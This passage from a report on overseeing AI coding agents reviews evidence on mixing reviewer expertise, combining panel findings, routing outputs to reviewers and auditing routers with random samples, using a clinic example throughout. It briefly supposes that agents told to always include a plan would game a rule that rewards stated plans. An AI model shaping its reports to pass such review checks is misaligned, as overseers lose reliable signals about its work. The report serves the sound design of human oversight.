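Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried the method on professional developers of NASA software, 12 in a pilot in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. On the first day, the developers reviewed requirements documents in their usual way. Two days later, they each learned one of the three perspectives and applied it to different documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 planted defects. Everyone worked alone, and the researchers then combined the findings of three people at a time to calculate what an average team would have found.

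| Run and documents | Teams reading as usual | Teams with three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and parking garage | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, cash machine and parking garage | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the perspectives if they made no difference.

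Most of the gain of 14 percentage points in the third row may have come from each person reading better, with only a little from the three people finding different defects. On those documents the average person found 24.6% of the defects when reading as usual and 32.1% with a perspective. If readers' misses were independent, that improvement alone would raise a team of three from 57% to 69%, a gain of 12 points. In 1995 the readers in the designer's role found 11 defects in the cash machine document, all but two of which testers or users also found.

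Practice may also explain part of the gain, because everyone used a perspective on the second day and no comparison group read the second set of documents in the usual way. However, the 1995 run assigned roles at random, so some people read from a perspective they had little experience of. That may have made the method look weaker than it is, although Basili and colleagues found little relation between years in a role and the share of defects found. Some of the more experienced developers went back to their usual way of reading.

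Basili and colleagues also summarise a 1995 experiment on defect-based reading by Porter, Votta and colleagues. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers with no procedure, and readers who followed a scenario did about 35% better than both. Concentrating on one class of defect did not make readers worse at finding the others, which suggests that a security instruction may not distract reviewers from ordinary bugs.

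Later results were weaker. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin found no significant difference between the three perspectives in how many defects readers found or which ones, and concluded that combining perspectives may not cover more defects than using one. Their simulation indicated that 30 participants were enough to detect fairly small differences, so the size of the experiment is not an obvious explanation for the null result. In at least one other comparison, simulated teams with a checklist did better than teams with different perspectives.

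A role changes what a reader looks for, but three developers in three roles still know roughly the same things, which makes these mixed results less surprising. For example, the clinic's web programmer could take the role of a pharmacist and still miss the wrong dose.

### Usability specialists and a telephone bank

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared three groups with different expertise: 31 computer science students with no training in usability, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double" specialists who also knew telephone systems. (Nielsen and Landauer later fitted their curves to the same three groups.) Everyone read the same printed dialogue, in which a customer tries to transfer $1,000 by pressing the buttons on a telephone, and judged it against general principles of good design. The dialogue had 16 known problems, including these.

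| Problem | Students | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers must enter the amount in cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| The system repeats a ten-digit account number instead of the account's name | 6% | 26% | 64% |
| The menu gives the number to press before saying what it does | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| **Average for all 16** | **22%** | **41%** | **60%** |

Anyone can see that entering $1,000 as 100,000 cents is awkward. Most of the double specialists, but hardly anyone else, noticed that the menu gave each number before the option it selected. This order matters much more on a telephone than on a screen, because a caller who hears "three" before "transfers" has to remember the number while deciding whether they want that option.

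Adding students to a group improved its results slowly. If each student had a 22% chance of finding each problem, five students would together find 71% of the problems. Nielsen's random groups of five found 51%, because about four-fifths of the students' findings were of the same five problems. Finding more than 75% took 14 students, while three usability specialists found 74% and three double specialists found 90%.

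Each of these groups had only one kind of reviewer, but the published rates can be used to estimate what a mixed group would have found. Multiplying the reviewers' chances of missing each problem suggests that two double specialists would find about 80% of the problems. Adding a third would raise this to 88%, while adding a student instead would raise it only to 82%. The double specialists did about as well as the other groups or better on every problem, so replacing one with a different kind of reviewer could only lower the share found. A mixed panel does better when its members are good at catching different failures, as the clinic's pharmacist and security engineer are.

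The true rates were probably lower than the published ones, because the list of 16 came from Nielsen and the evaluators themselves.

### Adding a statistician to a journal's reviewers

Journals send human-written papers to reviewers who know the subject, and those reviewers miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in it. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed it.

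Some of the reviewers had received training between papers, but it made only a slight difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials varied widely. A journal might do better to add a reviewer who already has the missing knowledge.

In *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*, Day, Schriger and colleagues (2002) examined what methodology reviewers contribute at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal had begun sending every research paper to one of two methodology reviewers as well as its regular reviewers. The two groups raised different issues. The regular reviewers paid much less attention to methods, and 45% of their comments had nothing to do with methodology or statistics.

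Different comments do not necessarily lead to better papers, so Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) ran a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers, and half were also meant to go to a statistical reviewer. The trial separately varied whether the clinical reviewers received a checklist of what a paper should report. Two people who did not know which papers had gone to a statistician scored each paper before and after revision on a scale from 36 to 180.

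Among the 115 papers that completed the process, adding a statistician improved the score by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Papers without one improved by about 4.6 points, so adding a statistician roughly doubled a modest improvement. The checklist added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

No group of papers received a third clinical reviewer, so the trial does not show whether the benefit came from statistical knowledge or just from one more reader. The largest gains were in quantitative methods, clear reporting of results and study design, which suggests that statistical knowledge mattered. But the papers reviewed by a statistician also improved in organisation and style, which another careful clinician could have helped with. The scores also depended on how well authors responded to their reviewers, so they do not measure what share of the problems reviewers caught.

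The checklist may have failed because the journal only enclosed it with a letter and never asked whether reviewers had used it. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested a more demanding version, which worked better. After an online course, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used a tool to judge nine specific points about how a trial was reported. They classified 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review. A guided novice may be a reasonable substitute for an expert when a precise question can expose the omission.

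### When pooling diagnoses helps

Medical researchers have tested pooled judgements on a much larger scale, using cases with a known answer. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, took 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They merged several people's lists, counting a second choice half as much as a first choice and a third choice one-third as much. A list counted as correct if its top three included the right diagnosis. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%.

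On their 166 cases that matched a specialist's field, such as a heart case for a cardiologist, the specialist was correct 66.3% of the time, barely more than the 63.9% for a single person from another field. Two doctors or students from other fields were correct 77.7% of the time when their answers were pooled. But when the gap in knowledge is wide, adding reviewers is a poor substitute for expertise. With the invented rates for the clinic, it would take 32 generalists who each catch 5% of wrong doses to match a pharmacist who catches 80%, even if the generalists' misses were independent.

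A weak member can also make a group worse than its best member. Kurvers and colleagues examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. Pooling the doctors' diagnoses beat the best doctor only when the doctors were about equally accurate. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for X-rays of the lower spine. Groups did better than their average member, but worse than their best member if their skills differed too much.

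A majority vote can be more or less accurate than its best voter, depending on how accurate the others are. Suppose three doctors vote on a yes-or-no question, they make their mistakes independently, and the best of them is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. If the other two are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, because they too often outvote the best doctor.

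Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing mixed groups in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from the same platform as Barnett and colleagues, with about 40,000 lists of diagnoses from doctors, and gave the cases to five AI models. When they compared groups of equal size, replacing one doctor with either of the two best models made the group more accurate.

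The doctors and models complemented each other because they made different mistakes. When a model's five suggestions left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Two models also agreed on their first choice more often than a model and a doctor did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong.

Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally improved the groups slightly. The difference in tasks helps explain the apparent conflict with the cancer results. Two people who are wrong about a yes-or-no decision always agree with each other, but an open question has thousands of possible wrong answers, so mistaken votes tend to be spread out while correct ones add up. Zöller and colleagues also gave more accurate sources more weight, which limited the effect of a weak one.

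The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and doctors improved the best of them the least, so the benefit of adding a doctor to a current model may be smaller. More recent work on panels of only AI models suggests that weak voters can still lower a panel's accuracy when there are few possible answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voted on 3,076 medical questions and were right 88.0% of the time, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. When only the larger model from each of six developers voted, accuracy rose to 89.0%.

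### The diversity theorem

Hong and Page formalized the argument for mixed groups in 2004. In their model, each problem solver takes a proposed solution, improves it until stuck, and passes it on to the next. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a group picked at random from a very large population of solvers does better than an equally large group of the individually best solvers from that population.

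The proof relies on a population so large that it contains many copies of every type of solver. The group of the best then consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group contains every type. The theorem assumes that whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one type can improve it, so the random group always reaches the best solution.

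The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this conclusion does little more than restate the theorem's assumptions. She also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations, which they had offered as further support, showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Her first point matters for review because the theorem assumes that somebody on the panel can catch each failure, which is what a team most needs to find out. The clinic's mixed trio, for example, has nobody who knows privacy law.

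### More reviewers, more vulnerabilities

The programmer Eric Raymond popularised Linus's law, the idea that all bugs are easy to find if enough people look at the code. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) tested this on human-written code from the Chromium web browser, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after accounting for file size.

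Files with more reviewers may have more vulnerabilities because risky files attract more reviewers. Suppose a project assigns five reviewers to its payment code and one to its help pages. The extra reviewers might reduce the share of payment files with a vulnerability from 10% to 6%, but if 1% of the help pages have one, the payment files are still six times as likely to be vulnerable. Accounting for file size does not remove this problem, because a short file that handles passwords is riskier than a long one that displays text.

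Files that are changed often probably accumulate reviewers too. Meneely found in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release. A change that touches many files may also need several reviewers, and Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were less likely to catch a security defect in such a change.

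The other explanation is that each reviewer assumes someone else has checked for security. One participant in the experiments by Braz and colleagues gave almost exactly that reason for missing a flaw. But reviewers can neglect a subject without relying on anyone else. Most of the regular reviewers in the study by Day and colleagues did not know that a methodologist would also read the paper, yet they paid little attention to methods.

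Paul and colleagues compared individual changes to Chromium OS and found no significant effect from the number of reviewers. This makes severe dilution less likely there, but it also gives little support to Linus's law. To separate the explanations, a team could plant the same failures in similar changes, randomly assign one, two or four reviewers to each, and tell only some reviewers how many others were reading. If reviewers caught fewer failures when they knew others were reading, that would be evidence of dilution.

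Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes. This result is harder to attribute to risky files attracting reviewers, because a project would presumably send its most sensitive files to people with that experience, which should make the files they review more likely to be vulnerable. It is still an association, but it suggests that a project worried about security should care more about who reviews a file than how many people do.

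### How a panel should combine its findings

Reviewers should normally finish reading before they talk to each other. Holzinger (2005) describes this as a rule of heuristic evaluation, the method Nielsen's evaluators used, and it is meant to keep reviewers' findings independent. If the security engineer starts a meeting by praising the clinic's code, a pharmacist who is unsure about one figure may not mention it. Separate lists also record which failures more than one reviewer found, and the team needs that overlap to estimate how many failures nobody found.

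A meeting afterwards can remove false alarms and duplicates, but it may also lose real findings. Basili and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which meetings did little to increase the number of defects a team found, because teams lost more findings than they gained. Discussion among AI models looks more promising. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that groups of models were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate on eye cases than the average of the same kinds of model working alone, and rarely lost a correct diagnosis. However, a simple vote might have produced some of the same gain.

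The panel then needs a rule for acting on its members' reports. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested three rules on radiologists' readings of mammograms. Under a majority rule, the patient returns for more tests if most of the radiologists think she should. A quorum rule requires some other number of votes, and a weighted quorum gives some radiologists' votes more weight. Compared with single radiologists, all three rules caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy patients.

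Voting suits mammograms because every radiologist is trained to answer the question. On a mixed panel, most members may have no informed opinion about the failure at issue. Suppose one in ten of the clinic's doses is wrong, and the pharmacist reports 80% of wrong doses and mistakenly questions 5% of correct ones. When the pharmacist objects to a dose, the probability that it is wrong rises from 10% to 64%. If two generalists who each question 5% of wrong doses and 1% of correct ones then approve the dose, that probability falls only to 62%, but a majority vote would release the dose by two to one.

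So a single objection should be enough to stop an output, at least until someone with the relevant knowledge has looked into it. This causes more false alarms. If three reviewers each mistakenly object to 10% of sound outputs, independently of one another, the panel will hold up 27% of them, and a panel of five will hold up 41%. The clinic can keep the delay short by asking for a reason with each objection. A quorum makes more sense within one specialty, for example when three pharmacists have read the same doses and only one has a doubt.

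Teams that use an AI model to merge reviewers' reports should check how it handles an objection that only one reviewer raises. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models each gave a diagnosis after seeing the opinions of five clinicians who were split between a correct diagnosis and a wrong one. Every model became more accurate with each additional clinician who supported the correct diagnosis. As the number of supporters rose from one to four, accuracy increased by 6.8 percentage points for the least affected model and 64.9 for the most affected. A model that depends this heavily on the number of supporters is likely to discard a specialist's objection that no other reviewer shares.

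Day and colleagues found that the methodologists and the regular reviewers often contradicted each other when both commented on a paper's methods, which leaves the author with incompatible instructions. A panel can avoid this by agreeing beforehand who has the final say on each subject, so that the pharmacist decides about the dose even if both programmers think it looks fine.

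## Assigning each output to a reviewer

The clinic's pharmacist can decide about a dose only if someone sends them the output that contains it. Routing means choosing which reviewers see each output or part of an output. A team can write simple routing rules in an afternoon. The most demanding methods learn from thousands of past decisions and compare every waiting output with every available reviewer. Most of the research on these methods used human-written code or simulated cases.

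### Fixed rules

Many teams start with a file ownership list, which assigns each part of a project to a person or team. On GitHub this is a text file named CODEOWNERS. Each line gives a pattern of file names and the owners of matching files. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub asks the owners for a review. Other rules assign reviewers based on how sensitive an area is, how much harm a system could do, or how senior the author is.

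| Rule | What it depends on | Who reviews | How the clinic's failures could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| File ownership list | Which files changed | The listed owners | A web developer owns the prescription page and doesn't know the medicine |
| Mandatory security review | Whether the change touches a named area, such as login | A security engineer | The page that exposes the records may be outside the named areas |
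| Risk tier | How much harm the system could do | Often the usual reviewers, with more of them or more checks | Extra web programmers would probably miss the dose too |
| Senior sign-off | The author's grade | A more senior engineer | A senior programmer may know nothing about pharmacy or privacy law |

Ownership lists work well for failures that depend on the surrounding code, because the owners usually know it, but badly for failures that can appear anywhere. The clinic could name the pharmacist as an owner of the file that converts doses, but an agent may put its next dose calculation in a new file that no pattern in the list covers. The list also goes out of date when people change jobs.

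A rule can depend on the content of a change instead of its location. For example, the clinic could send the pharmacist any change whose new lines contain "mg", "ml" or "dose", and send a privacy lawyer any change to a setting measured in years. This makes it more likely that the reviewer has the knowledge needed to catch a failure. But the rule would still miss a calculation where the agent called the quantity "strength", and it would waste some of the pharmacist's time on changes to the font of the word "dose".

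### Senior sign-off and risk tiers at Amazon

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the report, which drew on an internal email, and Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists. In a statement on its website, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

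The accounts also differ on AI's role in the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that a document for a meeting about the outages first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

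A temporary rule based on risk tiers has better support. A senior vice president told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail business, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, which cites internal documents reported by Business Insider. The rule covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists ordering and payments among them.

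A senior engineer would have recognised the bad advice only if they had known the wiki page was out of date. Whoever maintains the system probably knows that, whatever their grade, while a senior engineer from another team might trust the page too. Seniority can still help, for example because a senior engineer remembers earlier outages and has the authority to refuse a change. But in the Chromium OS study by Paul and colleagues, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect, so a long record of reviewing is a poor sign of specialist skill.

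A risk tier helps a team decide how much review an output should get, but the team needs another rule to decide who reviews it. The clinic's prescription page would belong in the top tier, but if that only means adding more web programmers as reviewers, they will probably still miss the wrong dose.

### Scoring reviewers by their past work

A large project can have hundreds of possible reviewers, too many to match to changes by hand. A reviewer recommender ranks them automatically, using the record of who has changed and reviewed which files. Asthana, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *WhoDo*, describe one that Microsoft built, and Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, give its formula. For each candidate, WhoDo calculates

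*S* = Σ [*c*(*x*) / *t*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) / *u*(*x*)]

where *x* stands in turn for every changed file and every folder that directly contains one. The candidate has changed *x* a total of *c* times, most recently *t* days ago, and has reviewed it *r* times, most recently *u* days ago. (The full formula allows different weights for changes and reviews and for files and folders, but WhoDo's creators set them all to 1.) WhoDo then applies a penalty for the candidate's *w* open reviews:

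final score = *S* / *e*^(0.5*w*)

Each open review therefore divides the score by about 1.65. The output is a list of candidates with the highest score first.

Suppose the clinic's change touches one file, and two web developers could review it.

| | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the file | 6, last one 3 days ago: 2.0 | 1, last one 10 days ago: 0.1 |
| Changes in the folder | 12, last one 3 days ago: 4.0 | 5, last one 5 days ago: 1.0 |
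| Reviews of the file | 4, last one 4 days ago: 1.0 | 2, last one 10 days ago: 0.2 |
| Reviews in the folder | 8, last one 4 days ago: 2.0 | 6, last one 5 days ago: 1.2 |
| **Sum** | **9.0** | **2.5** |
| Open reviews | 4, so divide by 7.4 | 1, so divide by 1.65 |
| **Final score** | **1.2** | **1.5** |

Nadia knows the file much better, but she is busy, so WhoDo puts Omar first.

The pharmacist has never changed or reviewed any code, so every term in their sum is zero, and their score stays at zero however much free time they have. The formula also measures recency only from the latest change. A developer who made 30 changes years ago and corrected a spelling mistake yesterday gets 31 points for the file, as if all 31 changes were recent.

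If a recommender always picks the person most familiar with the code, nobody else learns it over time. Hajari and colleagues simulated this on more than 80,000 past reviews from five projects, replacing one actual reviewer in each with the recommender's first choice. Recommenders based on file ownership concentrated knowledge in a few core developers. The recommender WhoDo also increased the number of files at risk of losing the people who knew them, because it chose developers who were less committed to the project.

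The SofiaWL recommender uses WhoDo's score unless two or fewer developers know one of the changed files. In that case, it favours someone who is likely to stay on the project and has the most to learn from the review. In the simulation, SofiaWL reduced the number of files at risk by 28% and the concentration of workload by 12%, and raised reviewers' expertise by 3%. But expertise here means familiarity with the files, so the simulation doesn't show whether these reviewers would have caught more failures.

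### What happened in field trials

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that taking workload into account improved review times at Microsoft by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. Some people complained that the system wrongly recommended them for other projects' changes. Ericsson's version ranked past reviewers reasonably well, but a manual evaluation on 47 changes found that it didn't reduce waiting time or workload, so the company decided not to introduce it.

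Rigby and colleagues ran three randomised trials at Meta, all on the company's ordinary code reviews.

| Trial | What Meta changed | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Introduced a faster recommender that used more information | 82,000 code changes | One of the top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59% |
| Winter 2023 | Moved less busy candidates up the list | 28,000 authors | Mixed: authors passed over less busy people who lacked experience |
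| Spring 2023 | Named one person when the author had chosen only a team | 12,500 authors | Changes spent 11.6% less time in review |

A team that sends outputs to a group could instead ask one named person to review each one. In the spring 2023 trial, this got the work done sooner, and Meta found no sign that reviewers rushed.

Meta assigned the recommenders at random, so the trials are good evidence about speed and convenience. But they don't show whether reviewers caught more defects, because Meta only measured things like how long reviews took and how often code authors accepted a suggestion. A recommender could do well on all of these measures while sending changes to people who approve whatever they receive. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed changes with a high risk of causing problems ("diff" is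 Meta's word for a pull request).

Meta's 2022 recommender relied mainly on social habits. The time a candidate had recently spent looking at the same author's changes accounted for 34% of its predictive power, and the number of reviews the candidate had been given accounted for 31%. Whether the candidate had previously changed the files accounted for only 5%. People often have good reasons to review for colleagues whose work they follow, but Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which some authors repeatedly chose familiar colleagues to avoid a rigorous review.

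### Why predicting the reviewer is the wrong test

Most recommenders never reach a field trial. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* found 29 evaluations that used stored data, just over half of which concerned reviewer recommenders. Researchers typically hide who reviewed each past change and check how high the recommender ranks those people. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct name. A recommender that always puts an actual reviewer first scores 1. Ericsson's recommender scored 0.37, which corresponds to a position of about 2.7.

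Hajari and colleagues object that this measure assumes the people who did the review were the right ones. At the clinic, the web programmer has reviewed every change to the prescription page, so a recommender that always named the web programmer would get a perfect score. One that named only the pharmacist would get zero, even though the pharmacist is the person who would probably have caught the wrong dose.

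Kamalı and colleagues cite research on the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. The usual test would still count a recommender as correct for naming the people who did those reviews.

The past choices may also come from an earlier recommender. *Using Large-scale Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Code Review Recommendations at Microsoft* (2022) acknowledges that its data show who joined each review but not whether the code's author or an older rule-based system had proposed that person. A new system could therefore score well by copying the old one's recommendations. Developers interviewed in a study that Hajari and colleagues cite complained that recommenders mostly suggest people they would have thought of anyway.

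A better test would plant failures of known types in a sample of changes, choose at random whether the recommender or the team's usual method picks the reviewer for each change, and compare detection rates. Meta's trials used random assignment but did not plant failures.

### Predicting which outputs will take the most effort

Before choosing a reviewer, a team may want to know which outputs need the most attention. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 public projects. They added up the reviews and comments on each pull request and called roughly the top fifth high-effort. They then used a model to predict which ones would be high-effort from only what is available when an agent submits its work, such as the number of changed lines, the types of file and the length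 of the description.

If a team reviewed only the 20% of pull requests that the model predicted would take the most effort, it would see 69% of the high-effort ones. Choosing at random would catch about 20%. When tested on newer pull requests, the model ranked a high-effort one above a lower-effort one 96% of the time. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time, so the model had mostly learned that bigger changes get more discussion. On projects outside its training data, the model's figure fell to 83% and the figure for size alone fell to 65%.

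This could help a team plan reviewers' time, but the effort a pull request takes to review doesn't show how dangerous it is. A long argument about names and layout makes a pull request high-effort, while one that nobody discusses is low-effort even if it contains a serious failure. In this collection, 28.3% of the pull requests merged within about a minute, which is too fast for a careful review of most changes unless someone had read the code before the agent submitted it. The model still learns from these cases that similar pull requests need little attention.

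Small changes are the biggest concern because they rarely attract much discussion. Among pull requests with fewer than 51 changed lines, only 3.5% of those the model ranked in the top fifth were high-effort. A team that followed the overall ranking would therefore seldom look closely at a one-line change to a dose or a retention period. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that signals such as size miss subtle logic errors, and they call for future risk models to catch them.

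### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases whether to accept the AI's answer or send the case to a particular person. An older approach, rejection learning, sends a case to a human whenever the AI is unsure. Learning to defer also estimates how likely each person is to be right, because handing over a difficult case doesn't help if the person would do worse than the AI.

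If reviewers had unlimited time and all mistakes cost the same, the system could send each case to whoever was most likely to get it right. But one excellent security engineer might then receive everything. The system therefore has to minimise the total expected loss within each reviewer's capacity:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the expected loss if reviewer *j* handles output *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the system makes that assignment and 0 otherwise. Each output gets exactly one reviewer, so Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *i*. Reviewer *j* can take at most *H*ⱼ outputs, so Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ for every *j*. Accepting the agent's work without human review counts as one more "reviewer" with no practical capacity limit.

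A detection table can supply the expected losses. The expected loss from each failure class is the probability that the output contains such a failure, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the reviewer's chance of missing it. The sum across classes is the expected loss of assigning the output to that reviewer. A fuller calculation would also include losses from false alarms.

For example, suppose the security engineer and the generalist each have time to review one output. Output A has an expected loss of 10 if nobody reviews it, all from failures like the clinic's exposed records. With the invented rates from the clinic's table, the security engineer catches 70% of these failures, leaving an expected loss of 3, and the generalist catches 15%, leaving 8.5. Output B also has an expected loss of 10 if nobody reviews it, but from a more familiar security flaw. The security engineer catches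 80% of those failures and the generalist catches 40%.

| | Security engineer | Generalist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 3 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Output B | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A system that takes the smallest loss first gives B to the security engineer, with a loss of 2, and leaves A to the generalist, with a loss of 8.5, for a total of 10.5. The best assignment gives A to the security engineer and B to the generalist, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9. The security engineer does better on B than on A, but using the engineer instead of the generalist reduces the loss by 5.5 on A, where the generalist would miss most of the failures, and by only 4 on B.

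### A test on simulated fraud analysts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on bank account applications that an alert system had flagged as possible fraud. The applications were synthetic but modelled on real ones. The experts were nine simulated analysts whose error rates depended on the details of each application.

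Some earlier methods assumed that every expert had judged every past case, which few workplaces could arrange. Alves and colleagues needed only one analyst's decision per case. They trained one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to predict whether a given analyst would judge a given application correctly. An optimisation program then assigned each batch of alerts within the analysts' workload limits. The main setting weighted a missed fraud about 18 times as heavily as the rejection of an honest applicant.

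Across six scenarios, the method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The published results suggest that this is relative to an earlier form of learning to defer. Compared with assigning alerts at random, the method reduced the cost by about 13% on average, but in one scenario it did no better. The analysts' accuracy was also hard to predict. In the two scenarios where false alarms cost least, the model did worse than chance at ranking which decisions would be correct.

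These savings are only a starting point for estimating what a team reviewing agents' work would gain. The method learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, all with known answers. A clinic might have a few dozen reviews by its pharmacist and never learn whether some of them were right. Fraud analysts also answer a yes-or-no question, while the clinic's code could contain any number of failures of different kinds. Most teams would probably find it more practical to estimate expected losses from a rough detection table with a few failure classes than from a trained model.

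Assigning several reviewers to the same output complicates the calculation because each reviewer's value depends on who else reads it. Suppose the generalist in the example has time for one more output. If the generalist also reads A, and misses failures independently of the security engineer, the expected loss on A falls only from 3 to 2.55. If the generalist instead reads a third output, C, which has the same risk as A and no other reviewer, the expected loss on C falls from 10 to 8.5. The second reading of A would be worth even less if the two reviewers tended to miss the same failures. The system therefore has to estimate the expected loss for each possible group of reviewers.

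### Where routing breaks down

A router that relies on an agent's own description of its work can choose the wrong reviewer. The clinic's agent accurately describes its change as a form for requesting repeat prescriptions, but if the description doesn't mention the dose conversion, the router will choose a web programmer. In Dao and colleagues' data, a language model working from descriptions alone predicted effort barely better than chance. That result concerns effort rather than subject matter, but it is another reason to base routing on what the agent changed.

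Rules that reward particular wording also stop working once people adapt to them. Dao and colleagues recommend quickly rejecting complex pull requests that don't include a plan, because agents that stated one were less likely to abandon the work after feedback. If many projects adopted that rule, developers would soon tell their agents to always include a plan, and having one would be a much weaker sign that an agent will keep working after feedback.

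Past reviews don't show who is good at catching a new class of failure. If the clinic began prescribing for children, the right dose would often depend on the child's weight, and the clinic would have no record of which reviewers were good at checking that. A recommender would still rank reviewers based on unrelated work, and the list would look as authoritative as any other. The clinic should choose reviewers by hand for the first few outputs of a new kind and record which failures they find.

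When specialists are overloaded, a router that balances workloads may replace them with people who lack their knowledge. Under WhoDo's penalty, ten open reviews divide a security engineer's score by about 148, so an idle colleague with 1% of the engineer's unadjusted score would rank higher. The output is then reviewed sooner, but by someone less likely to catch the failure. Meta limited this risk by using a weaker penalty and reordering only the five best candidates. A team could also let the output wait for the security engineer, or send them only the part that needs their knowledge.

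Good routing can also make specialists look worse than they are. If the security engineer gets all the difficult outputs and the generalist gets the easy ones, the generalist may have the higher detection rate. Alves and colleagues warn that this could unfairly damage the records of the most skilled analysts. A router that uses those rates to assign outputs could also make worse assignments as a result.

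### Checking a random sample of what specialists did not see

A team's records can show what a specialist found in the outputs they received, but not what they would have found in the rest. If the clinic's router sends the pharmacist only changes that contain "mg", "ml" or "dose", every dose error the pharmacist reports will come from a change with one of those words, so the rule will seem to work perfectly. An error in a change that uses "strength" instead will be found only if a patient or the pharmacy notices it, and the router will keep sending similar changes elsewhere.

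The remedy is to give the pharmacist a random sample of the outputs that the router sent to other people. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 outputs a year and the router sends 100 to the pharmacist. The pharmacist also reviews a random 60 of the other 900 and finds a wrong dose in two. That rate, 3.3%, suggests about 30 wrong doses among the 900. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of dose errors, the estimate rises to about 38.

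With only 60 reviews, this is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the errors that the pharmacist would have reported runs from about 8 to 100 of the 900. Still, two errors show that the rule misses some changes it should catch, and reading those two changes may suggest how to improve it. Finding no errors would be only mildly reassuring, since as many as 5% of the outputs could still contain one that the pharmacist would have reported.

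The clinic can sample some kinds of output more often than others. For example, it could check one in five of the outputs that mention a medicine and one in thirty of the rest, then count each error found as five or thirty errors, respectively, when estimating the total. But every output needs some chance of selection. If the clinic never samples changes to its settings files because they seem safe, it can't learn whether they are. It also needs to sample separately for each specialty, because a pharmacist's extra reviews are unlikely to reveal that the clinic keeps records for too long.

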